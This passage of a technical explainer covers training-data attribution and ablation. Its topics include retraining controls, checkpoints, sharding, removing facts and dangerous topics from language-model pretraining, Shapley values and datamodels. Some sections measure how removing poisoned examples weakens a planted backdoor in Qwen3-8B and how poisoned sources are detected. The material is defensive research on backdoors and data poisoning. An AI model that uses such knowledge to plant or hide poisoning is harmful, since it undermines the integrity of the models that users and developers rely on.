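The two runs in a pair can still diverge. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that extremely small changes early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, though this sensitivity faded quickly as training continued. In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025), a change of size 10⁻⁷ was enough to cause divergence. Removing a row from an early batch is a larger change, so part of the difference within a pair may be unrelated to the row's content. Averaging over many seeds reduces this part.

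### Keeping the two runs aligned

Pairs lose much of their benefit if a deletion shifts every later batch. *LoRIF* (2026) avoids this by shrinking the affected batch from eight examples to seven and leaving the other batches unchanged. If all examples draw random numbers from one stream, a deletion also shifts the numbers that later examples get. *Machine Unlearning for Federated Socially Fair k-Means Clustering* (2026) solves this by giving each slice of the data its own seeded stream. Under stated conditions, its update after a deletion provably gives the same model as retraining from scratch with the same seed.

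Abdullah X aimed for runs that match in every bit. His program resets the random-number generators before each small batch, records the learning rate and order of examples, and restricts the software to deterministic operations. On a single graphics processor, he replayed training of a larger Pythia model with the deleted examples masked, and the result exactly matched a separate run in all 2.8 billion parameters and the optimizer's state. Both runs used largely the same code, so the match does not rule out a bug they share. He did not test training on several processors, and the guarantee holds only for the same hardware and software versions.

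Determinism makes a result repeatable, but repeating the same pair gives the same number and no new information about other seeds. A related mistake is to train one original model and repeat only the removal. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained image classifiers with 75 seeds and applied approximate unlearning methods to each one ten times. With *I* original models and *J* removals from each, the variance of the average result is

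(variance between original models + variance between removals/*J*)/*I*

Increasing *J* shrinks only the second term. For UNSIR, one of the methods tested, the variance in accuracy on the forgotten images averaged 38.6 between original models and 22.9 between removals. Ten removals from one model would give a standard error of 6.4 percentage points, while one removal from each of ten models would give 2.5. The same arithmetic applies to restarting many times from one checkpoint.

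### Random-removal controls

Removing any large group may harm the model simply because it leaves less data. A random-removal control measures this harm by deleting the same number of rows at random and retraining with the same seeds. The effect of the chosen group is its result minus the control's. In Li and colleagues' test with mislabelled photographs, removing a random 10% lowered accuracy by 1.67 points, while removing TracIn's selection raised it by 3.20 points, a difference of 4.87 points.

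The randomly removed rows should resemble the chosen ones except in the property being tested. If every chosen row is a fraud, removing ordinary payments is a poor control because it leaves all the frauds in place. For this reason, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, removed only training examples of the same class as the test example. They used up to 100 correctly classified test examples. For each one, they removed the training examples that an attribution method ranked highest, retrained from scratch and checked whether the prediction became wrong. They repeated this with larger removals and compared the share of wrong predictions with the share after random removal.

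That comparison is essential because some correct predictions are near the decision boundary and will flip in any new run. The procedure also stops at an example's first flip, so a chance flip after a small removal presumably counts as a flip for larger removals too.

A control retrained with nothing removed is also useful. In the photograph test, removing 1% at random lowered accuracy by 2.58 points, more than removing 10% did. Li and colleagues attribute the unstable results at 1% to the small number of top-ranked examples, but that cannot explain a drop after random removal. Retraining itself may have lowered accuracy relative to the original run, and retraining on all the data would have tested this.

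When researchers plant the fault themselves, they can also remove exactly the rows that contain it and measure the largest possible improvement. The next table shows this for the backdoor in Qwen3-8B. Each run removed 500 of the 5,000 training examples.

| Examples removed | Share of poisoned examples removed | Backdoor success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11% | 81% |
| Gradient similarity, answer logit | 22% | 80% |
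| TracIn, response loss | 50% | 56% |
| TracIn, answer margin | 75% | 5% |
| TracIn, answer logit | 84% | 5% |
| All the poisoned examples | 100% | 5% |

Removing about a fifth of the poisoned examples did almost nothing, while removing three quarters worked as well as removing them all. After the smaller removal, the remaining examples still produced nearly the same effect, as the duplicate row B′ did in the fraud filter. An experimenter who removed only 100 poisoned examples would probably have concluded they were harmless. Removing groups of several different sizes guards against this mistake.

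### Restarting from a checkpoint

Retraining can start from a checkpoint saved before the first use of the removed data, because every earlier step is the same in the original and altered runs. The checkpoint must include the optimizer's state, since many optimizers keep averages of past gradients. The result exactly matches retraining from scratch with the same seed if the rest of the run repeats the original batches, apart from the removed data, and uses the same learning rates and random numbers.

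How much retraining a checkpoint saves depends on where the removed data appeared in the run. In Abdullah X's Pythia 160M run of 1,266 steps, deleting 1% of the texts, all from late in training, meant repeating 40.8% of the steps. Deleting a random 5% meant repeating nearly all of them, because some of those texts appeared at the very beginning. If *m* removed examples lie at random positions in a single pass, the expected share of training to repeat is about *m*/(*m* + 1), even with a checkpoint just before the first one.

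| Examples removed | Expected share of training to repeat |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 20 | 95.2% |
| 203 | 99.5% |

When a model trains for several passes over the data, retraining can skip less of the original run, because every example appears in the first pass. With five passes, restarting from a checkpoint just before a random example first appears skips only about 10% of the training on average.

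The log of batches and settings took only 4.1 MB for the larger Pythia model, but each checkpoint took 11.1 GB, so ten checkpoints would need 111 GB. Saving checkpoints does not reduce accuracy because it does not change how the model trains.

An experimenter who knows in advance which file to test can put it at the end of a single pass through the training data. If the file fills the last tenth of the steps, each removal run takes about a tenth of the compute of a full run. Kwok and colleagues' findings suggest that runs that separate late should also diverge less by chance. However, the experiment measures the file's effect at the end of training, which may differ from its effect when mixed with the rest of the data.

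### Training on separate shards

Under SISA, the method from *Machine Unlearning*, the bank might split its data into 20 parts, called shards, and train a separate model on each. To remove one row, the bank would then retrain only one model, on a twentieth of the data.

SISA can also divide each shard into slices. The model trains on the first slice, then on the first two together, and so on, saving a checkpoint before adding each new slice. When data is removed, training restarts from the last checkpoint saved before the affected slice was added. This gives an average speedup of at most 1.5 times for one removal, because the later stages use the most data and almost every removal repeats them. Storage grows in proportion to the number of slices, so 20 shards with 50 slices each produce 1,000 saved models. Slicing did not reduce accuracy as long as total training time stayed the same.

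Sharding can greatly reduce accuracy because each model learns from less data. The following results are for 20 shards with 50 slices each.

| Data | Rows removed | Speedup over full retraining | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 4.63 times | under 2 points |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 18 | 2.45 times | under 2 points |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |

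The ImageNet figure counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the model's top five. Starting from a pretrained network reduces the loss in accuracy. With a network pretrained on ImageNet and ten shards of CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, top-five accuracy fell by less than 1 point and first-choice accuracy fell by about 4 points.

The speedup also disappears as removals spread across shards. With 20 shards, removing one row affects 5% of the data, removing eight random rows affects about 34%, and removing 60 affects about 95%. Putting rows that are likely to be removed together in the same shard avoids this. The bank could give the purchased file its own shard, but the model trained on that shard would then learn only from the purchased payments. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) uses shards and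 slices to remove whole classes. The same choice arises there because removing a class that is spread over every shard affects every model.

For an ablation, the bank should average the shard models' scores instead of taking a majority vote, since changing one vote in 20 rarely changes the outcome. If one model's score moves by 0.2, the average moves by 0.01. The noise also shrinks by a factor of 20, because the other 19 models are identical in both runs.

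The result is an exact counterfactual for the combined shard models. If the bank uses a single network trained on all the payments, removing the same data may affect that network differently, so the bank would need to retrain it without that data to find out.

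## Removing text from language model training

Information in a text corpus is harder to isolate than a file purchased by a bank, which knows which rows came from the file. The fact that Paris is the capital of France appears in many documents, in different words, so deleting one of them is like deleting row B while its duplicate B′ stays in the data. To remove the fact, an experimenter has to find the documents that convey it and then remove their influence without repeating the whole training run, which is very expensive.

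Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, set out a procedure for doing both:

1. Choose test items that show the behaviour of interest, such as questions the model has just learned to answer.
2. Search the stretch of training data just before that point for documents that match those items.
3. Replace or edit the matching documents.
4. Restart from the checkpoint before that stretch, train on the altered data and test the model again.

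Nadkarni and colleagues used OLMo 2, a family of language models whose developers published the training data, its order and many checkpoints. They retrained the 1-billion-parameter model for 500 steps at a time and the 7-billion-parameter model for 150. These runs came from early in training, when both models learned most of the facts tested. Over 96% of the replacement documents had exactly as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as the originals, so the amount of training barely changed. Runs on identical data still gave different results, which the researchers attribute to spreading the work over many processors, so they repeated each run three or five times.

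### Facts, pronouns and exam questions

The first case study tested whether a model learns a fact from documents that mention both the fact's subject and its object, such as France and Paris. In each of four tests, Nadkarni and colleagues took 62 to 367 newly learned facts and replaced every document in the preceding stretch of training that mentioned both the subject and object of any of those facts, which changed 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents. Accuracy on the facts fell, but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always guessing the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either the subject or the object suppressed the learning completely, but required changing 17% to 44% of the documents.

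Accuracy on the other facts hardly changed, which suggests that the replacements did not damage the model in general. But most of those facts were not newly learned, so they may have been harder to disrupt. Removing random text and measuring accuracy on the same target facts would be a stricter test, especially when the experiment changes almost half the text.

Nadkarni and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They took facts that the model would have learned in the next stretch and moved the matching documents earlier in training. Accuracy rose well above the guessing score, but the model still got some of the facts wrong.

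The second case study concerned gender bias. The test sentences mention two professions and a pronoun, as in "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", and the model must identify which person the pronoun refers to. Nadkarni and colleagues chose sentences that the model interpreted correctly only when the pronoun matched the stereotype for the profession. They then found the training documents mentioning those professions and changed the stereotypical pronouns to the other gender.

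The edits changed 4.5% to 12.1% of documents but only 0.4% to 0.7% of tokens. They reduced the bias in both models, for professions stereotyped as male and as female, and the reduction was larger in the smaller model. Each test used only 18 to 91 sentence pairs, so one changed answer in the smallest test moves accuracy by more than 5 percentage points.

The third case study used multiple-choice questions, which often contain no convenient pair of names to search for, so Nadkarni and colleagues used two other search methods. BM25 scores documents by the words they share with the question and answer, while DPR compares numerical representations of their meaning. For each question, the researchers replaced the 1,000 highest-scoring documents. The table gives the percentage of target questions each model answered correctly. Always choosing the most common answer would score 25% to 28%.

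| Model | Question set | Documents replaced using BM25 | Original data, retrained | BM25 matches replaced | DPR matches replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | MMLU (57 subjects) | 10.2% | 89.8 | 76.0 | 86.0 |
| 1B | OpenBookQA (science) | 3.8% | 88.7 | 70.2 | 78.0 |
| 1B | SciQ (science) | 15.4% | 89.8 | 48.3 | 59.4 |
| 7B | MMLU | 10.0% | 84.8 | 46.8 | 57.1 |
| 7B | OpenBookQA | 6.6% | 78.0 | 65.3 | 70.0 |
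| 7B | SciQ | 21.3% | 80.6 | 50.6 | 55.0 |

The run used to select these questions answered all of them correctly, but models retrained on the same data answered only 78% to 90% correctly. Without the retrained control, the 7B model's accuracy on OpenBookQA would have appeared to drop by 35 points after BM25 replacement instead of 13.

In every case the models still did far better than guessing. Nadkarni and colleagues conclude that removing relevant documents does not always prevent learning. They suggest that the model may have learned part of the answer from earlier data, combined information from several documents, or been trained on relevant documents that the search missed.

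The searches were imprecise. Nadkarni and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge a sample of the matched documents, and it found that 10% to 61% had enough information to answer the question, depending on the question set and search method. This share doesn't measure how many relevant documents the searches missed. For the fact questions, replacing the matched documents with unrelated ones had about the same effect as replacing them with documents that expressed the same kind of relation about other subjects, such as another country's capital, so the documents that mattered were apparently those that named both the subject and the answer.

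### Removing facts from Persian text

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, compared narrow and broad removals over a much longer stretch of training to test whether a model can answer questions in Persian using facts it learned in English. They continued training a 572-million-parameter model, already trained on English, on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, mixed with some English to limit forgetting.

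Their test covered 500 facts. For each one, the model chose between the right answer and four plausible wrong ones, so random guessing would score 20%. They trained a separate model on each version of the Persian text:

| Persian training text | Share of text removed | Accuracy in Persian | Accuracy in Persian on facts the model got wrong in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Persian training | | 26.0% | 24.1% |
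| Full text | none | 46.6% | 32.1% |
| Without sentences naming both subject and object | 0.61% | 40.0% | 30.1% |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% | 24.4% |
| Sentences naming the subject replaced with neutral ones | 8.09% | 28.0% | 19.7% |
| Without random sentences (random-removal control) | 7.79% | 47.2% | 30.1% |

The control kept every sentence that named a subject or object from the test. It removed nearly as much text as the broad removal, but accuracy stayed about the same as with the full text. The 14-point drop after the broad removal therefore came from the content of the missing sentences, not from having less text.

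Training on the full Persian text raised accuracy by 20.6 points. After the narrow removal, 14.0 points of that gain remained, which Oji and colleagues attribute to information spread across sentences. For example, a document might say, "Einstein moved to the United States in 1933. He died in Princeton." Neither sentence names both Einstein and Princeton, so the narrow removal keeps both sentences. The broad removal deletes the first sentence, leaving nothing to connect "He" with Einstein.

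Knowledge carried over from English might also explain the remaining accuracy, but it does not easily explain the difference between the two removals. The two models scored similarly in English (52.8% and 51.6%), but their accuracy in Persian differed by 7.6 points, or 38 facts. Oji and colleagues put more weight on the facts that the models got wrong in English, where the scores were 30.1% and 24.4%, a difference of only about 12 facts. With one model for each version of the text, the results don't show how much the scores would vary between seeds.

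Some knowledge probably carried over from English. After the broad removal, the model answered 39.9% of questions correctly in Persian when it knew the fact in English, and 24.4% when it did not. The model without Persian training had almost no such gap. The carry-over depended on how often the subject appeared in the English text. The model scored 46% to 51% on facts about subjects with between 100,000 and 10 million mentions. For subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions, it scored close to the 26% that the model without any Persian training reached.

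Removing a well-known fact from the training text in one language may therefore not remove it from the model. English and Persian use different scripts and share almost no vocabulary, so more knowledge might carry over between closely related languages, though Oji and colleagues did not test this.

More facts appeared to survive removal when the wrong answers were easier. When Oji and colleagues drew the wrong answers at random from other facts of the same type, accuracy after the broad removal was 42.4%, compared with 32.4% with harder ones. A model can choose Iran as the birthplace of someone with a Persian name from the name alone, so an experimenter who uses easy wrong answers may mistake that inference for a memorized fact.

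### Testing whole sources on small models

Developers of large models usually need to know whether to include a whole source, such as a collection of textbooks. Training the full model with and without each source would take too much compute, so they train small proxy models instead.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this process for Beam, a model that uses 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion parameters for each token. Midtraining is a stage after pretraining that concentrates on specialized skills. The company tested each new source for this stage in a separate small run, with half the data from the existing mixture and half from the new source.

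This design makes a source's effect easier to see. Unlike a removal, however, it measures the effect of giving the source half the training data, when its final share may be much smaller. The new source also replaces half the old mixture, so a poor result could come from losing the old data.

For pretraining, Reflection AI tested changes on a series of models that used between 300 million and 6 billion parameters per token. Models below 500 million gave little useful signal. The company expressed each result as compute efficiency:

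compute efficiency = (computing the old recipe would need to reach the same loss) / (computing the new recipe used)

A value of 1.10 means that the old recipe would have needed 10% more compute. Reflection AI treated changes under 5% as noise from the random seed and data sampling.

Small runs can also mislead because they repeat less data. If the full run reads a source of 1 billion tokens four times, a run one hundredth as long would need 40 million tokens from that source and could draw them all without repeating any. To match the repetition, Reflection AI would instead give the small run 10 million tokens of the source and repeat them four times. Without this correction, a small but excellent source could look better in the small run than it would in the full run.

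In Reflection AI's tests, the best amount of web text to keep depended on model size. The company sorted English web text into 20 quality tiers and varied how many it kept while holding the total amount of training fixed. Keeping the top three tiers worked best for the smallest models, and keeping the top six worked best for the largest ones tested. Removing tiers four to six would therefore have helped the small models and harmed the larger ones. For Beam, the company extrapolated from these results and kept nine tiers.

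### When a proxy's ranking carries over

*DataDecide* (2025) measures how often results from small models correctly predict which of two training corpora is better for a larger model. The experiment used 25 corpora, models of up to 1 billion parameters and three seeds. Ranking the corpora by the performance of 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted the better corpus for the 1-billion-parameter model in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

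The proxy run's learning rate also affects how reliable its rankings are. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that rankings from small GPT-2 models had a correlation above 0.90 with those from larger, well-tuned models, provided the small models trained with a low learning rate. This held across different batch sizes and amounts of training data. A developer who uses the large model's learning rate for the proxy may therefore get a less reliable ranking.

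A proxy can also be useful without ranking everything correctly. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) describes using proxies with 125 million to 760 million parameters to choose training data for a 760-million-parameter model. Data chosen with proxies of every size gave much better results than random data, and the benefit started to shrink only when the proxy's compute fell to a quarter of the larger model's.

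The models in these comparisons had at most about 1 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about a model of Beam's size. Comparing whole corpora is also easier than measuring the effect of removing one source from a mixture, because the differences are usually larger. A proxy is most trustworthy when the difference between two sources is well above the noise and keeps the same sign as the proxies get larger.

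### Filtering a topic from pretraining

Some developers remove text about a topic from the training data to stop a model from learning dangerous information. These experiments are also unusually large ablations, because they train a model from scratch without the text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a shorter final stage. They repeated a little of the remaining text for the filtered models so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

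O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with questions on harmless but related biology. When the models had to rate each possible answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did better on ordinary multiple-choice questions, perhaps because of clues in the answers. In the original version of the test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues may have remained. Filtering did not noticeably lower scores on unrelated subjects.

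A model may score low because it lacks the information or because it has the information but does not use it. Further training helps distinguish the two cases, since hidden knowledge should return quickly. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the models' scores on the biology questions did not rise. Models that had learned the material and then been trained to suppress it recovered rapidly. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of the removed subject, more than ten times as much as the suppressed models could withstand. These results are good evidence that the filtered models lacked most of the information.

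The filtered models did well on questions that came with a passage containing the answer. Removing the text had prevented them from storing the facts, but they could still reason from information about the subject in a passage they were given.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In the most effective version, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder and did not train the model to predict it.

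The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents was far less effective, matching an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. One likely reason is that documents on other subjects can contain medical phrases. If an article on growing vegetables mentions food poisoning, a document filter has to discard the whole article or keep the phrase. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Apart from a slight drop in biology, their knowledge of other subjects did not fall.

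Filtering seems to work less well for general tendencies than for facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. These models did not consistently resist further harmful training better than unfiltered models did. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a model can pick up a tendency such as rudeness from many kinds of text.

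### Where the information survives

Removing text often leaves the same information elsewhere in the training data, in a paraphrase, in another language or in evidence from which the model can infer it. Even finding every direct statement is difficult. To find text saying that Einstein worked in physics, Oji and colleagues searched for ten pairs of terms, combining two Persian forms of his name with five Persian terms for physics. This search would miss a sentence that calls him "the author of the theory of relativity".

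Small fragments of text can together teach a model something. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early language model that learned some basic French from occasional phrases, such as quotations, in its English training documents. A filter that keeps every document written mainly in English would leave these phrases in place.

Errors in the filter have a similar effect. Rathi and Radford's classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens. Adding even slightly more errors at random made the filter much less effective. Removing text more aggressively can compensate, because it catches more medical tokens, but it also removes useful text and makes the model worse at other subjects.

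A perfect topic filter could still miss influential text. Rathi and Radford's classifier detects medical content, which is not quite the same as text that improves a model's medical ability. A chemistry lesson that never mentions medicine, for example, might help a model learn how a drug works. Rathi and Radford suggest removing text based on its measured influence instead, using methods that the next two sections cover.

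*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filters medical text from pretraining and also adds occasional training steps that make the model worse at predicting it. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. This may be useful for safety, but it doesn't produce a counterfactual model, because training against medical text is different from never seeing any.

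## Measuring the effect of many subsets

Removing duplicates one at a time hides their effect, as with rows B and B′ in the fraud filter. Removing both together reveals it, but a set of 50,000 rows contains about 1.25 billion pairs and far more groups of other sizes, too many to test individually. It is more practical to train models on many subsets of the data and work out each row's contribution from the combined results.

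### One row at a time or in every order

Suppose a new training set has three rows, A, B and C, and that A and B are duplicates. Either A or B raises the model's margin on a test example by 1, but having both adds nothing more. C raises the margin by 0.5 whichever other rows are present. The margin is 0 with no rows and 1.5 with all three.

Removing only A or only B leaves the margin at 1.5, while removing only C lowers it to 1. The leave-one-out effects of A, B and C are therefore 0, 0 and 0.5, where a positive number means that the row raised the margin.

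The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, instead averages each row's contribution over every possible order of adding the rows one at a time.

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The leave-one-out effect is the right number for deciding whether to delete one row and keep the rest. The Shapley value is better for dividing the total margin of 1.5 among the rows, for example to pay the people who supplied them, but it predicts the effect of a single deletion poorly. A has a value of 1/2, yet deleting it alone changes nothing. The values of A and B add up to 1, which is the effect of deleting both, but such sums don't always match the effect of deleting a group. With three copies, each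 would have a value of 1/3, and deleting two of them would still change nothing.

### Sampling orders

For *n* rows, the Shapley value of row *i* is

φᵢ = (1/*n*) Σ [*V*(*S* with *i*) − *V*(*S*)] / C(*n* − 1, |*S*|)

Here *V*(*S*) is the output of a model trained on subset *S*, and the sum covers every subset that lacks row *i*. C(*n* − 1, |*S*|) is the number of those subsets that are the same size as *S*. For row A, the subsets are the empty set, {B}, {C} and {B, C}, and adding A to them raises *V* by 1, 0, 1 and 0. The formula gives (1/3)(1 + 0/2 + 1/2 + 0) = 0.5, as in the table.

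Ghorbani and Zou derive this formula from three conditions. A row that never changes the score gets zero, two rows that always contribute equally get equal values, and a row's value for a sum of two scores is the sum of its values for each. The leave-one-out effect, which they reject, also meets all three as stated. It fails a fourth condition, efficiency, which requires the values to add up to the difference in score between training on all the data and training on none. In the three-row example, that difference is 1.5, but the leave-one-out effects add up to 0.5.

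Computing the values exactly requires training a model on every subset, which is over a million models for 20 rows. Ghorbani and Zou instead sample random orders of the rows. For each order, they add one row at a time, retrain, and record the change in the score. Once the score is close to the full-data score, they stop adding rows and record zero change for the rest. Without this shortcut, 100 orders of 1,000 rows would take 100,000 training runs.

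They tried the method on health records from UK Biobank, using 1,000 people to predict breast cancer and 1,000 to predict skin cancer. Removing the people with the highest values from the training data made the predictions worse, while removing those with the lowest values improved them. They also trained a second model to estimate the value of 2,000 new candidates from their records. The cancer predictor improved more when they added the candidates with the highest estimated values first than when they added candidates at random or by leave-one-out score.

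The same calculation works for whole data sources. When Ghorbani and Zou valued the data from 22 health centres for predicting colon cancer, Nottingham's had a clearly negative value. Age was the strongest predictor in the data as a whole, but in Nottingham the people with and without a diagnosis did not differ significantly in age. They suggest that such differences between Nottingham and the overall data explain the negative value.

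### Datamodels

A datamodel is a regression that predicts a model's output from the list of rows it trained on. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, used a linear one:

*g*(*S*) = θ₀ + θ₁*z*₁ + θ₂*z*₂ + ⋯ + θₙ*z*ₙ

Here *zᵢ* is 1 if row *i* is in the subset and 0 if it is not, and the weight θᵢ is the row's estimated contribution. To fit the weights for one test image, they trained a model on each of many random subsets, recorded its margin on the image, and minimized

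average of [*g*(*S*) − measured margin]² + λ(|θ₁| + ⋯ + |θₙ|)

The last term, a penalty known as LASSO, sets many weights to exactly zero. Without it, datamodels fitted to 300,000 trained models were less accurate on new subsets than datamodels fitted with a well-chosen penalty to only 10,000.

Ilyas and colleagues trained those 300,000 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 and another 150,000 on halves of a set of satellite images. In *Datamodels*, a talk about the same work, Mądry puts the total at about 500,000. Across all subset sizes, the project trained about 4 million models. Each CIFAR-10 model took 17 seconds on one graphics processor, so the 300,000 took roughly a week on a machine with eight. The same models can be used for every test image, because a new image needs only a new regression.

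On new random halves of CIFAR-10, the predicted margins correlated at above 0.99 with the measured margins, which were averaged over 100 models per subset. Pooling many test images raises the correlation, because some images are easy whichever half of the data the model is trained on. But the predicted and measured margins were also closely related for individual images.

Removing chosen images is a harder test, because the datamodels had learned only from random subsets. Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 images that various methods had picked out as important to a prediction. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on the satellite images. They also used the datamodels to search for small sets of training images whose removal would make a prediction wrong. They found a set of 250 or fewer for about half of 300 test images, and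 a set of fewer than 40 for a fifth. Retraining without these sets confirmed the result for over 90% of the test images. The best alternative method needed to remove more than 600 images to change a fifth of the predictions.

The size of the subsets affects the weights. In the three-row example, A raises the margin only when B is absent. If each subset includes each row with probability *p*, a regression on enough subsets gives A a weight of 1 − *p*. The weight is 0.9 when subsets contain a tenth of the data, 0.5 when they contain half, and 0.1 when they contain nine tenths. As *p* approaches 1, the weight approaches zero, which is A's leave-one-out effect.

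Ilyas and colleagues saw something similar in photographs. For one test image, datamodels fitted on subsets containing 10% of the training data found a set of near-duplicates that datamodels fitted on 50% subsets missed. But small subsets work less well when the prediction for an unusual image depends on only a few training images. Most small subsets lack those images, so the regression may spread their effect over many irrelevant ones.

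### The average marginal effect

When we don't know which subset size will reveal a row's effect, we can average the effect over several sizes. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, when they planted 50 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 to cause a specific mistake. Removing a random half of the data did not weaken the mistake, so each poisoned image's leave-one-out effect was close to zero. The mistake disappeared only as they shrank the subsets from about 50% of the data to 10%.

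Their average marginal effect is

AMEᵢ = average of [*U*(*S* with *i*) − *U*(*S*)]

where *U* is the measured output. To draw each subset *S*, they pick a probability *p* from a list and include every other row with that probability. If *p* is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the average marginal effect equals the Shapley value. For row A, it is the average of 1 − *p*, or 0.5.

Lin and colleagues estimate all the effects with one regression. Instead of 1 and 0, row *i* has the value 1/(√*v* · *p*) when a subset includes it and −1/(√*v* · (1 − *p*)) when it does not, where *v* is the average of 1/[*p*(1 − *p*)]. This scaling stops the larger subsets from distorting the smaller ones' results, and each fitted weight times √*v* estimates the row's effect. With *M* trained models, and only *k* of *N* rows having any effect, they prove that LASSO's total error is at most a constant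 times

√(*k* log *N* / *M*)

Keeping the error fixed therefore takes on the order of *k* log *N* models. Doubling *N* from 50,000 rows to 100,000 raises the number of models by only about 6%, but doubling *k*, the number of rows that matter, doubles it.

To limit false alarms, Lin and colleagues paired each row with a dummy that was drawn at random in the same way but not used in training. They selected a row only if its weight exceeded the dummy's by a threshold. The table shows how well this identified poisoned sources, which could be single images, users or web addresses. Precision is the share of selected sources that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned sources that were selected. The numbers of models are calculated from the multiples of *k* log₂ *N* that Lin and colleagues report.

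| Data | Sources | Poisoned | Models trained | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, subtle poisoning | 4,960 | 10 | 980 | 96.1% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, visible trigger | 49,970 | 20 | 2,500 | 95.3% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR-10, visible trigger | 50,000 | 50 | 12,500 | 96.9% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, visible trigger, fine-tuned | 50,000 | 50 | 18,700 | 97.5% | 87.1% |
| Handwriting, by user | 3,578 | 10 | 1,900 | 100% | 78.9% |
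| ImageNet, by web address, fine-tuned | 5,025 | 5 | 740 | 100% | 78.0% |
| Amazon reviews, by user, fine-tuned | 1,000 | 11 | 2,600 | 99.0% | 97.3% |

Fine-tuning here means continuing to train the full model on each subset, which takes less compute than training from scratch. Nearly all the rows the method selected were poisoned, but in two tests it missed more than 40% of the poisoned images, so someone using it to clean a data set could not assume that the remaining data was safe.

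This method suits planted poison because few training rows affect the prediction. If an ordinary prediction depended on 250 of 50,000 images, the same multiple that gave 12,500 models would give about 62,000 models.

Grouping the rows can reduce the computation needed. Lin and colleagues divided 300,000 reviewers into 300 groups and included or excluded whole groups, then individual reviewers within them. With 1,500 models, this method found about 60% of the poisoned reviewers with almost no false alarms, while treating every reviewer separately found none with the same number of models.

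### From training rows back to source rows

The rows discussed so far belong to the finished training table. A bank that wants to value its raw files must also know which training rows disappear when it removes a source row, and a provenance polynomial records this. *Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over End-to-End Machine Learning Pipelines* (Karlaš, Dao and colleagues, 2022) combines these polynomials with Shapley values in a system called DataScope.

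DataScope handles three kinds of data preparation: a source row can produce one training row, a source row can produce several, or a training row can join two source rows. Even with a record of which source rows produced each training row, computing an exact Shapley value would normally require training on every subset. DataScope avoids this by replacing the model with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training row (or takes a vote among several). This classifier needs no training, so DataScope only has to count the subsets in which each row would determine the prediction.

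Suppose the three training rows most similar to a test example are *x*, *y* and *z*, in that order. Rows *x* and *z* are labeled correctly, and *y* is labeled incorrectly. The score is 1 if the prediction is correct, and 0 if it is wrong or there are no training rows. Adding *x* raises the score from 0 to 1 unless *z* is present without *y*, so its Shapley value is 5/6. The value of *y* is −1/6, because adding it lowers the score only when *z* is present without *x*. The value of *z* is 1/3.

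If one source row produced both *x* and *z*, removing it would delete both. That source row has a value of 1, because the prediction is right whenever the row is present. The source of *y* has a value of 0. Adding the separate values of *x* and *z* would have given 7/6, so the bank needs the lineage before it calculates the values.

With a single nearest neighbour and no joins, the calculation takes time proportional to *N* log *N* for *N* source rows. With several neighbours and a join, the time can grow as fast as *N*⁴.

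Scaling and imputation do not fit this scheme because they use values from the whole table. DataScope calculates the averages and ranges once, from all the data, and reuses them for every subset, ignoring how removing some rows would change the values in others. Karlaš and colleagues examined 500,000 pipelines from Microsoft and found that the vast majority either fitted the scheme already or fitted it with this approximation.

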